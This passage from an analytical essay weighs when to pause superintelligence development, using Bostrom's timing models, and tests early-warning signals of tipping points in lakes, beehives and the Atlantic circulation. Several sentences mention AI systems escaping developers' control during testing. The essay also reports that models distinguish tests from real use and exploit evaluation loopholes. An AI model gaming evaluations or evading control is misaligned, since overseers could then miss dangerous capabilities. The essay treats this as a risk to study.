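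(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The more useful calculation allows for delay. Each year of safety research lowers p by a fixed share, but a fortieth of the population dies while waiting. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) · ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

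where r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, people should launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in its online version gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
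| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. The length of the wait also depends on the discount rate and on how good life is after the launch. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, discounting the future at 3% lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero.

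The death rate in these calculations is too high for short delays. A fortieth of the population is about 200 million people a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, while most people alive today will die decades from now. Putting 0.8% into the formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of today's population rises as it ages, but the best delay in this case is still several years.

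The real death rate also makes it easier to judge a short pause. If a six-week pause postponed such a launch by the full six weeks, about 7 million people would die in that time, or 0.09% of the population. The pause would be worthwhile, even for someone who cares only about people alive today, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

### When to pause, and what tests add

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after developers can build the system but before they release it widely, because they can then study the actual system and use it to help with safety research. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down. In most versions of this model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

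The advice assumes that people can safely build and study the system before releasing it. If the threshold is the point at which a system can escape its developers' control during testing, the catastrophe may happen before release.

One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests. At first, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. Leaving aside any improvement from safety work, one pass lowers the average risk to about 20%, and a second to about 12%. The tests can identify very dangerous systems but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help, because developers can launch early after several passes and keep working after failures. Bostrom stresses that this benefit depends on developers being willing to change their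 plans in response to the results.

Waiting can be dangerous if existing AI systems could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Under Gan's rule, an extra month is worthwhile if research during that month reduces the hazard still ahead by more than the existing systems add. If they add a hazard of 1% a month and the hazard still ahead totals 30%, research has to remove more than a thirtieth of that total each month. The rule assumes that developers resume at their old pace after the wait, but growing supplies of computing power could let them go faster.

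Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work may move to less careful developers, or a short pause may become permanent. These are reasons to design a pause well. Bostrom doesn't claim that the models alone support any policy.

Critics object mainly to what the models leave out. Häggström points out in *Full speed ahead!* that the models ignore future generations, and that they count how long and how well people live but mostly ignore what people want. Many people want humanity to continue and would refuse a large risk of extinction however much it raised their own life expectancy. Häggström also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a question Bostrom doesn't discuss.

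In the discussion below the online version, one critic argues that the choice of ethical view settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replies that it is worth working out what a serious view implies even if that view isn't the whole truth, and that governments already give much more weight to living citizens than to people in the distant future. This fairly defends the exercise but limits the result. Bostrom's earlier work found that very long delays can be best for someone who gives future generations full weight, if the delays lower the risk of extinction. The case for haste also depends on AI being the only route to much longer lives, and Bostrom accepts that other treatments for ageing could justify waiting far longer.

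### How much evidence to demand

Policymakers must also decide what to do while the evidence about AI is incomplete. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

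Waiting doesn't guarantee better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. In 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards. This was a mild form of the reversed burden of proof, because failing to show safety led to precautions but didn't stop the release.

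In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI policy on evidence and also use policy to produce more of it. Their proposals include encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harms after release and protecting independent researchers who look for flaws.

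In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn that a high standard of evidence can become a way to delay regulation. They compare current debates to those over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries tried to put off action by calling for more research. A high standard also leads regulators to neglect some risks, because common, easily counted harms meet it first and a catastrophe that has never happened may not meet it until too late. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study the risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

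The two papers therefore agree on much of what to do first. Rules that require companies to disclose and test impose a small burden compared with a halt, and they are useful under any of the three versions of the precautionary principle. They do not settle whether development should continue at full speed while the evidence comes in.

In value-of-information terms, evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision, which suggests a way to tell a genuine request for evidence from a delaying tactic. People who want more research before any restraint should be able to name a finding that would persuade them to slow down, and say when they expect to have it. If the only finding they would accept is the catastrophe itself, the research can't affect their decision in time. People who want proof of safety before any further progress should likewise be able to say which test results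 would satisfy them.

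## How ecologists detect an approaching tipping point

Because a safe step doesn't show how near the threshold is, ecologists have looked for *early-warning signals*, which are statistical changes in a system's behaviour that could show the threshold is near before anyone crosses it. The best-known signals come from *critical slowing down*, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of tipping point. People can measure this slowing without knowing where the threshold is.

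### Two stable states in one lake

Suppose the bed of the shallow lake responds gradually as the stock of nutrients rises, instead of releasing its full 8 tonnes a year as soon as the stock passes 40 tonnes. In the equation that Li and colleagues review, this means setting the sharpness α to 20 and leaving the other values unchanged.

If the farms put in 16 tonnes a year, the stock can settle at about 32 tonnes, with clear water, or at about 47.5 tonnes, with murky water. Ecologists call these *alternative stable states*, because after a small disturbance the lake returns to whichever state it was in. Inflow and losses also balance at 40 tonnes, but this balance is unstable. From just below 40 the stock falls back to 32, and from just above it climbs to 47.5. A storm that washed in 8 tonnes at once would turn the clear lake murky, even if the farms changed nothing.

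As the farms put in more, the clear state and the unstable balance move towards each other. At 17 tonnes a year they are at 35.1 and 37.6 tonnes, so a storm would need to bring only 2.5 tonnes to push the lake past the unstable balance. At about 17.15 tonnes a year they meet and disappear, and the stock climbs to about 50 tonnes. A *fold bifurcation* is a point where a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear. The lake's hysteresis comes from a second fold at about 15 tonnes a year, where the murky state disappears.

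The gap between the two folds can be much wider. In *Time scale of resilience loss*, Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) use a model of phosphorus in a lake with values based on field observations. The clear state vanishes when the yearly input passes about 1 gram per square metre, but the murky state vanishes only when the input falls below about 0.52 grams.

### Why recovery slows down

When the lake holds one extra tonne of nutrients, it loses half a tonne more each year, which pulls the stock back towards its stable state. The bed also releases slightly more, which pushes the stock away. The net pull, k, is 0.5 far from the fold, where the bed releases almost nothing, and falls to zero at the fold, where the two effects cancel.

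The table follows the clear lake as the farms increase their inflow. The last two columns assume that the random disturbances stay the same.

| Inflow (tonnes a year) | k | Years until half a disturbance is gone | Correlation between yearly readings | Variance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
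| 17 | 0.21 | 3.3 | 0.81 | 2.4 |
| 17.1 | 0.13 | 5.5 | 0.88 | 4.0 |

Most of the slowing in recovery happens very close to the threshold. At 16 tonnes the farms are 93% of the way there, but recovery takes only about 14% longer than at 10 tonnes. How early the slowing starts depends on how gradually the bed releases its nutrients, and some thresholds have no slowing before them.

Rain, wind and other small disturbances affect a lake all the time, so observers can estimate k from ordinary fluctuations. The simplest model is

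dx = −k · x · dt + σ · dW

where x is the distance from the stable state, σ is the strength of the random disturbances, and dW is the random push during a short time dt.

If nothing else disturbs the system, a fraction exp(−kΔt) of any deviation remains after a time Δt. This fraction is also the correlation between readings taken Δt apart, which ecologists call *autocorrelation*. The random pushes add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while the pull towards the stable state removes 2k times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/(2k).

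Suppose k falls from 1 to 0.1 and the readings are one day apart. The share of a deviation that lasts until the next reading rises from 37% to 90%, so the correlation between consecutive readings rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded.

It helps to look at both the variance and the correlation. If the weather becomes twice as rough, σ doubles and the variance quadruples, even though k hasn't changed and the lake is no nearer to a threshold. In this simple model, the correlation would stay the same.

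### From readings to a warning

Analysts first remove trends and regular cycles from the data. A steady rise makes neighbouring readings similar even if a lake recovers from disturbances immediately, so it could be mistaken for slower recovery. Batt and colleagues had algae readings taken every five minutes, and they fitted possible trends and daily cycles and subtracted them.

The analyst next chooses a window, such as the latest 28 days, calculates the variance and correlation within it, then moves the window forward and repeats the calculation. A longer window gives more precise estimates but blurs the timing of any change. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried windows of 14 to 42 days on data from a lake and found that those shorter than about 20 days gave noisy results.

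Even a 28-day window gives an imprecise estimate of k. With readings over a time T, the standard error is roughly √(2k/T). If k is 0.1 per day and T is 28 days, the error is about 0.085, almost as large as k. Such a window can reveal a fall in k from 1 to 0.1 per day, but not a small change. Readings every minute would help little, because each would mostly repeat the last. Consistent with this, Batt and colleagues found that autocorrelation rose in much the same way whether they used readings five minutes or two days apart.

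Finally, the analyst tests whether the statistics have risen, often using Kendall's τ. This is the share of window pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A steady rise gives 1, and no trend gives about 0. But overlapping windows share most of their readings, so the statistics can drift upwards for a long time by chance. Analysts can allow for this by simulating many records with a constant k and counting how many give a τ at least as high.

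If a similar system is available for comparison, ecologists can test the difference between the two instead. In one set of lake experiments, a rise in a statistic counted as a warning when it went more than two standard deviations above the level in an untouched lake.

### Disturbing the system on purpose

Researchers can push a system slightly and time its recovery instead of waiting for natural fluctuations. If k is 1 per day, half of the disturbance is gone in about 17 hours. If k is 0.1, that takes a week. A single push can show what passive monitoring takes weeks to show, but it must be large enough to stand out from the natural fluctuations and small enough to be safe. When the farms put in 17 tonnes a year, a test that added 3 tonnes to the lake would itself turn the water murky.

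In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Annelies Veraart and colleagues tried this method on a laboratory population of cyanobacteria, the microbes behind many toxic algal blooms. Strong light damages cyanobacteria, but a dense population survives because its members shade each other. Above a critical light level, the shade is no longer enough and the population collapses. The researchers raised the light in steps, repeatedly diluted the population to remove a small part of it, and measured how fast it grew back.

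The population recovered more slowly as light neared the critical level, and this slowing appeared over a wide range of light levels. The autocorrelation of the population's natural fluctuations also rose, which suggests that passive monitoring can replace deliberate disturbances. Veraart and colleagues still thought that chance events make it impossible to predict when a collapse will come. They suggested using recovery rates to rank systems from resilient to fragile, a more modest aim than locating a threshold.

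### Adding predators to a lake

Carpenter and colleagues tested the signals on a whole lake. Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in Michigan, were one lake until people divided it with an earth dam. Paul Lake had 200 to 330 adult largemouth bass, which eat smaller fish. Peter Lake had about 39, and small fish dominated it. The researchers wanted to make Peter Lake like Paul Lake, a change that Seekell (2023), who worked on the experiment, describes as a shift from dominance by prey to dominance by predators.

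They added 12 adult bass in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,300 young. The small fish gathered in shoals, and their numbers fell. Larger water fleas, which graze on algae more effectively, became more common because fewer fish were eating them. The amount of algae swung up and down until about mid-August 2010, when the two lakes looked alike.

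The researchers measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every day for three summers, and calculated the statistics over 28-day windows. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of the 2009 season and early in 2010. The rate of recovery was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. Paul Lake had no similar pattern, so the weather is unlikely to explain the changes in Peter Lake.

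Carpenter and colleagues report that the signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But this figure isn't the lead time, because the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and the experiment didn't test whether people could still have stopped the change.

### Stopping when the alarm goes off

In 2015, a second experiment in Peter Lake tested whether people could act on a warning. Michael Pace and colleagues describe it in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017). They added nutrients to the lake to cause an algal bloom, and decided in advance how far the statistics had to rise before they would stop. They also monitored Paul Lake, which received no extra nutrients, and a third lake, which received them throughout.

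Researchers began adding phosphorus and nitrogen to Peter Lake on 1 June. The phosphorus came to 3 milligrams per square metre per day, or about 80 grams a day for the whole lake. The alarm went off four weeks later, and the researchers stopped adding nutrients on 29 June. The University of Virginia's *Scientists develop early warning system* reports that the algae then declined quickly and the lake came to resemble the one that had received no extra nutrients. A large bloom formed in the lake that was still receiving nutrients.

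Before this work, people could forecast algal blooms only a few days ahead. Carpenter, who also took part, told PBS Wisconsin that the new method gives two to about six weeks of warning (*Study shows possible way to head off algal blooms*).

The automatic sensor data that Batt and colleagues analysed make the result less clear. Chlorophyll in Peter Lake peaked between about 9 and 19 June, but autocorrelation began to rise sharply only around 19 June, so by this measure the warning came after the first peak. Chlorophyll was also low again by the time the nutrient additions stopped. Earlier analyses used hand-collected samples and sensor readings of a different pigment, so the apparent timing depends partly on what people measure. The evidence that stopping helped also comes from comparing one lake where the nutrients stopped with one where they didn't.

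Other experiments suggest that the signals often work, but no single statistic is reliable. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* describes six experiments in which researchers added nutrients to whole lakes. Five of the experiments produced blooms, and at least one indicator rose before the algae peaked in all but one instance. But when researchers track several indicators, at least one is more likely to rise by chance. If each of five independent indicators gave a false alarm 10% of the time, at least one would do so 41% of the time.

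In 2015, a rise in autocorrelation had set off the alarm. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* describes a later experiment in which autocorrelation gave little or no warning of the bloom. Comparing readings from different parts of the lake also helped little. The standard deviation within a rolling window did give advance warning for most of the quantities measured. A manager who had relied on autocorrelation because it had worked in 2015 would probably have missed the second bloom.

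Farmers would find such a warning harder to use than the experimenters did, because the experimenters could stop adding nutrients the same day, while farmers can't quickly remove fertiliser already in the soil. Pace said in *Scientists develop method to warn of toxic algae blooms before they develop* (2016) that managers could use the warnings if they can reduce nutrients or treat the algae rapidly. Pace added that it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start, which means cutting back without waiting for a warning.

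### Measuring the distance to a moving boundary

Critical slowing down is most useful when conditions change slowly. For faster changes, Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026) propose a different kind of signal in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*. They use a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation whose state consists of two numbers, the saltiness of the North Atlantic and of the tropical Atlantic. The question is whether the circulation will collapse when fresh water flows in quickly.

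Whether the circulation will recover or collapse depends on its current state and on how the inflow will change. A boundary separates the states that lead to recovery from those that lead to collapse, and it moves as the inflow changes. Ritchie and colleagues calculate this boundary by starting at the end of the period and working backwards. Their warning is the distance from the current state to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. In their tests, this warning compares favourably with simpler rules based on fixed limits.

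They also give an example in which faster change prevents tipping. A stable state disappears for a while as conditions change, and then returns. If conditions change slowly, the system has time to move to the other stable state and remains there. If they change quickly, the first state returns before the system has moved far from it. At speeds in between, small random disturbances determine the outcome.

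The method requires a model of the system and a forecast of what will push it, but no record of the past. Anyone who has both the model and the forecast already knows much of what the traveller at 5 is trying to find out, so the method is better suited to working out whether a fairly well-understood system is already committed to collapse than to finding an unknown threshold. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognise which simulated systems will tip. Ritchie and colleagues note that these networks can predict well, but that it is hard to tell which features the predictions depend on.

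### Why the signals worked in lakes

Carpenter and colleagues deliberately created ideal conditions for detecting the signals by changing the lake slowly compared with how often they took readings and how fast the algae responded. The formulas for variance and correlation require slow change because they describe small movements around a stable state that hardly shifts within one window. In one of Batt and colleagues' simulations, the phosphorus input rises steadily for 200 years and passes the point where the clear state vanishes. The lake lags so far behind that it never changes abruptly in that time, so its water shows no obvious sign that the clear state has gone.

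The lakes also produced enough data quickly because algae can reproduce within hours or days, so a month of daily readings covers many generations. The phosphorus model can take decades to settle after a change, so a comparable record would have to be much longer. Carpenter also warned in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

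The researchers knew what was pushing the lake and what to measure. Earlier experiments and a model had led them to expect that more bass would eventually disturb the algae. They didn't know the exact mechanism of the change, but they didn't need to, because recovery slows before both a fold and a *Hopf bifurcation*, in which a steady state gives way to regular oscillations. Batt and colleagues think the bloom in the later experiment resembled a Hopf bifurcation rather than a fold. The measured quantity does have to take part in the change, though. A lake's saltiness, for example, has little to do with algal blooms, so monitoring it would probably give no warning of one.

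Finally, the researchers had a second lake with the same weather. In June 2015, autocorrelation also rose in Paul Lake, where nobody had added anything, and peaked at about the time it began to climb in Peter Lake. Someone watching Paul Lake alone could have mistaken this for a warning. The difference between the lakes was more informative, because it kept growing after Paul Lake's autocorrelation had peaked. Neither the global climate nor AI development as a whole has an untouched counterpart for comparison, so any similar signals there are harder to interpret.

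## When warning signals fail or come too late

Outside the favourable conditions of the Peter Lake experiments, a system can tip without slowing down first, or slow down and never tip.

### Tipping without slowing down

In *noise-induced tipping*, random disturbances push a system into another state while the underlying conditions stay the same. One large storm, or several smaller ones close together, can turn a clear lake murky. The lake's pull towards the clear state doesn't weaken beforehand, so it recovers from earlier disturbances as fast as ever and the warning signals don't appear.

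The danger depends very strongly on the size of the disturbances. Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, give the usual approximation for the average time before such a system tips:

C · exp(ΔU / D)

Here ΔU is the height of the barrier between the two states, D is the strength of the disturbances, and C depends on the system. In Ritchie and Sieber's model, ΔU is 4/3 and C is π, so the average wait is about 1.9 million units of time if D is 0.1 and about 2,500 if D is 0.2. The hazard rate is constant while conditions stay the same, so moving slowly through a fragile range increases the total risk.

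A system can also tip because conditions change too fast for it to keep up, even though it would have stayed stable throughout the same change if it had been slow. This is called *rate-induced tipping*. Ritchie and Sieber give the example of peat soils, which have a stable state at any fixed air temperature but can heat up and release their carbon in a burst if the air warms faster than a critical rate.

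Before a fold, the system behaves like a marble in a bowl that is getting shallower. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl keeps its shape but slides along the table. The faster it slides, the further the marble rides up the side, until it goes over the rim. Ritchie and Sieber's model of this is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

where x is the position of the marble and λ is how far the bowl has moved. The bottom of the bowl is at −λ − 1 and the rim is at −λ + 1, so they are always 2 apart. Zhang (2023), in *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping*, works out a safe speed for systems with one variable. If the bowl never moves faster than this, the marble stays in. The table gives Zhang's result for the same model.

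| Total distance the bowl moves | Safe speed |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Any speed |
| 3 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| Unlimited | 1 |

No survey of levels could find this danger, because it depends on both speed and distance. Slowing down can remove it completely, even if nobody learns anything along the way. Slowing down without learning doesn't help with the fixed threshold in the running example, where two half-steps are as risky as one full step.

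Once Ritchie and Sieber add random disturbances to their model, variance and autocorrelation do rise, but late. When the bowl is moving fastest, autocorrelation has only just begun to rise and variance has hardly changed. The marble is most likely to escape about 1.5 time units later, so there is still some warning, but by then most of the fast change that causes the escape has happened.

Some systems never settle at a steady state, so the idea of recovery hardly applies to them. Hastings and Wysham argued in 2010 that many ecosystems don't behave like a marble in a smooth bowl and won't show the usual signals before a sudden change. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes one of Hastings and Wysham's models, a food chain of three species that move between six patches of habitat. The populations fluctuate chaotically, that is, irregularly but within limits.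 A small increase in the randomness of the environment wipes out the top predator, and the variance of the populations doesn't change beforehand. In a model Schreiber published in 2003, the variance falls as predators bring their prey closer to extinction, so someone watching for a rise would mistake the fall for a good sign.

### Slowing down without tipping

Suppose the lake bed responds more gradually, with a sharpness α of 8 instead of 20. As the farms raise their inflow from 10 tonnes a year to 15.9, the net pull k falls from 0.49 to 0.09, and the variance rises about fivefold. But k never reaches zero, and at 22 tonnes it is back up to 0.46. Anyone who saw only the statistics up to 15.9 tonnes would wrongly expect a collapse.

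The lake does turn murky, and its stock of nutrients rises steeply, from 33 to 46 tonnes, as the inflow goes from 15 to 17. But the stock never jumps, and the lake clears again if the farms return to 15. Its recovery is slow, but that doesn't mean an irreversible step is near. People can reasonably try an inflow they can retreat from, so mistaking this lake for one with a fold would make them too cautious.

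### What an alarm shows

Researchers often test warning signals on past collapses by checking whether variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that this can make a useless signal look good. The fallacy is named after trials like one in California in the 1960s, in which an expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions, more than one person might match, so the chance that a matching person is innocent can be far higher than 1 in 12 million.

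Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions, so no threshold was coming nearer. In 266 simulations, the population died out by chance. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population dies out by chance only if a run of bad luck shrinks it quickly, before it can recover towards its normal size. This decline produces a series of similar, unusually low readings, which can raise both statistics even though recovery hasn't slowed. A researcher who collected only the collapses would count these rises as successful warnings.

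Managers need to know how likely a collapse is after an alarm, which can be very different from how likely an alarm is before a collapse. Suppose 5% of lakes are heading for collapse, and a signal detects 80% of them but also gives a false alarm in 10% of safe lakes. Out of 1,000 lakes, 50 are heading for collapse, and the alarm goes off in 40 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the 950 safe lakes. A collapse is therefore about 30% likely after an alarm (40 of 135 lakes) and about 1% likely without one (10 of 865).

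If researchers pushed half of the lakes towards collapse in an experiment, 89% of the same signal's alarms would be real. A signal can therefore do very well in experiments even if most of its alarms in ordinary monitoring are false. Such a signal can still be useful, since a 30% chance of collapse may well justify action where a 5% chance did not.

Those error rates are also optimistic. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, studied three records: 40 readings from a simulated population, 16 from water fleas in a laboratory, and 121 from an Antarctic ice core covering the start of an ice age. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, and ran each model 500 times to test how well a rising trend in variance distinguished the two.

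| Record | Collapses caught with 5% false alarms | False alarms when catching 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 81% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 93% |

An alarm that went off at random 5% of the time would also catch 5% of collapses, so the variance was nearly useless for the water fleas and the ice core. Yet conditions were favourable, since the unstable systems really were approaching a fold. Boettiger and Hastings did better by comparing how well the two models explained the readings, which caught 61%, 34% and 100% of the collapses at a 5% false alarm rate. The data therefore contained more information than the variance captured, but using it required correctly guessing the kind of threshold ahead.

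### Where to set the alarm

With a given indicator and given data, people can miss fewer collapses only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose an indicator averages 0 in safe lakes and 2 in lakes heading for collapse, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Again, 5% of lakes are in danger. A false alarm costs 1 because people restrain the farms for nothing, and a missed collapse costs L. The alarm level that minimises the average cost is

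1 + ½ · ln(19 / L)

where 19 is the number of safe lakes for each one in danger.

| Cost of a missed collapse | Best alarm level | Collapses missed | Safe lakes with a false alarm | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 25% | 9% | 30% |
| 100 | 0.17 | 3% | 43% | 11% |
| 1,000 | −0.98 | 0.1% | 84% | 6% |

When a missed collapse means a loss of 1,000, the best alarm goes off in most safe lakes. The average loss is 0.87 per lake, compared with 0.95 for restraining every lake without measuring. As with the imperfect test of the next step, a mediocre signal helps little when the possible loss is very large.

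Scientists usually keep the false alarm rate at 5% whatever the stakes. Boettiger and Hastings object that this convention treats a false alarm as worse than failing to predict a catastrophe. The table supports them, since a 5% rate would be too low even when a missed collapse is only ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Tests on lakes and beehives

In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes around the world. They first looked for changes that behaved like a fold, with a sudden jump, two distinct states and some hysteresis. They found such changes in only four lakes, and in each, only one group, either the plant or the animal plankton, met the criteria. Other lakes also changed abruptly, but apparently in ways that can happen without critical slowing down beforehand.

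O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data to give each method its best chance. The most successful methods combined the records of several kinds of plankton and were right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both figures are uncertain enough to be compatible with a coin toss. One version of a neural network correctly classified 92% of the monthly records that led to a fold-like change, but only 20% of those that didn't. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it may still be useful where missing a collapse does more harm than acting needlessly. If 5% of lakes were in danger, though, only 5.7% of the lakes it flagged would be.

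These records are much sparser than the daily readings from Peter Lake, so they show how well the signals work with the data managers usually have. More frequent readings don't solve every problem. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses temperatures that sensors recorded every 20 minutes in ten Italian beehives. Five colonies were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived.

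Proverbio and colleagues measured how often a collapsing hive showed a stronger warning trend than a surviving one. Chance would give 0.5, and the scores were 0.53 for variance and 0.38 for autocorrelation. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.66, but even at its best alarm level, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. With so few hives, chance can easily shift these scores by 0.2, so the experiment can't rule out a moderately useful signal. Proverbio and colleagues also simulated a colony under steadily worsening conditions. A year of data gave no lasting signal at any sampling rate, and with an unrealistically long record the signal took about 1,600 days to appear.

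It is also unclear how often ecosystems have detectable thresholds. In 2020, Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues pooled more than 4,600 measurements of how human pressures affect natural communities. They found that a small change in pressure rarely produced a detectable threshold response, a kind of result that *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) describes. But their simulations also showed that modest random variation can hide a real threshold. The result therefore casts more doubt on whether people will see thresholds in field data than on whether the thresholds exist.

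### The dispute over the Atlantic

In the best-known attempt to turn these signals into a date, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% confidence range of 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements go back only to 2004, so they used North Atlantic sea surface temperatures since 1870 instead. They assumed that the circulation was moving steadily towards a fold, used the variance and autocorrelation to estimate how much the pull back towards its current state had weakened, and extended the trend to the point where that pull disappears.

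Small errors can change such a projection a great deal. If conditions move steadily towards a fold, k² falls roughly in a straight line. Suppose it has fallen from 1 to 0.6 over a century. The line reaches zero in another 150 years. But if errors in the old readings exaggerated the fall and k² is really 0.9, zero is 900 years away. If k² is really 0.4, zero is only 67 years away.

Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues examined these errors in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (2024), including the assumption of a steady approach to a fold, the use of temperature to represent the circulation, and the gaps in old temperature records. Using the same general method, they obtained collapse dates from 2050 to 8065. So wide a range undermines the prediction of a date, but it doesn't show that the circulation is safe, and its early end is close to the Ditlevsens'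 estimate.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the view that the Atlantic circulation (AMOC) is nearing a threshold. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes a different claim, that the currents have already weakened. Both could be right, because a system's average state may change little before a fold even as it recovers more slowly from disturbances. But if temperature is a poor guide to the strength of the currents, it may also be a poor guide to how fast they recover.

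It is also unclear what the signals would warn of. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) raises the possibility that only part of the circulation would fail. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether the collapses in ocean simulations are true shifts between two stable states or temporary responses. Temporary responses could still do great harm, but people would have less reason to treat crossing the threshold as irreversible.

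### Whether a warning leaves enough time

A correct warning is useful only if it leaves enough time for people to decide and then act, and for the system to respond. In the shallow lake with a sharp fold, the clear state vanishes at an inflow of about 17.15 tonnes a year. Suppose the inflow grows by 0.1 tonnes a year, the farmers need two years to agree on cuts and one year to make them, and fertiliser already in the soil keeps washing out for another four. The farmers then need at least seven years of warning.

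At 17 tonnes the variance is 2.4 times its original level, a fairly clear signal, but the fold is only 18 months away. At 16 tonnes the farms would still have more than 11 years, but the variance has risen by only about 10%, and in a lake that recovers this slowly, measuring it to within 5% would take about 1,600 years of readings. The farms could act on the faint signal and accept many false alarms, or they could slow the growth of the inflow. If it grew by only 0.02 tonnes a year, the lake would take seven and a half years to get from 17 tonnes to the fold, which is just enough time if people recognise the signal at once.

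A fast remedy may still work after the threshold is crossed. If the inflow passes 17.15 tonnes and comes back down soon enough, the lake doesn't have time to turn murky. Ritchie and colleagues cite an inverse-square law under which, close to a fold, an overshoot that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as large without tipping the system.

In 2009, Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock compared a fast and a slow remedy in a model of a lake fishery. Large fish eat small fish, but the small fish also eat the young of the large ones. Too much angling can tip the lake into a state in which small fish dominate. Building houses along the shore can do the same, because it removes the fallen trees where young fish hide. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) reports that the warning indicators rose sharply only once the shift had begun.

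That is early enough to limit angling, which people can stop almost at once. According to Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), cutting the catch ten years into the shift could still prevent a permanent change. Restoring the shoreline had to start at least 45 years before the shift began. Carpenter, quoted in Devitt's *Study* (2009), explained that "it takes too long to grow the trees". Even an immediate response to the alarm would come more than four decades too late, so people would have to protect the trees long before any indicator moved, based only on the knowledge that young fish need them.

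## Measures of AI capability and of the speed of AI research

Developers and outside evaluators publish many measures of AI progress, and any of them could serve as an indicator of an approaching threshold. The experience with lakes suggests four tests for each one:

1. Does it move before the threshold? In the fishery model, the warning indicators rose sharply only after the shift had begun.
2. Does anyone know how it is linked to the danger? A lake's saltiness is easy to measure but has little to do with algal blooms.
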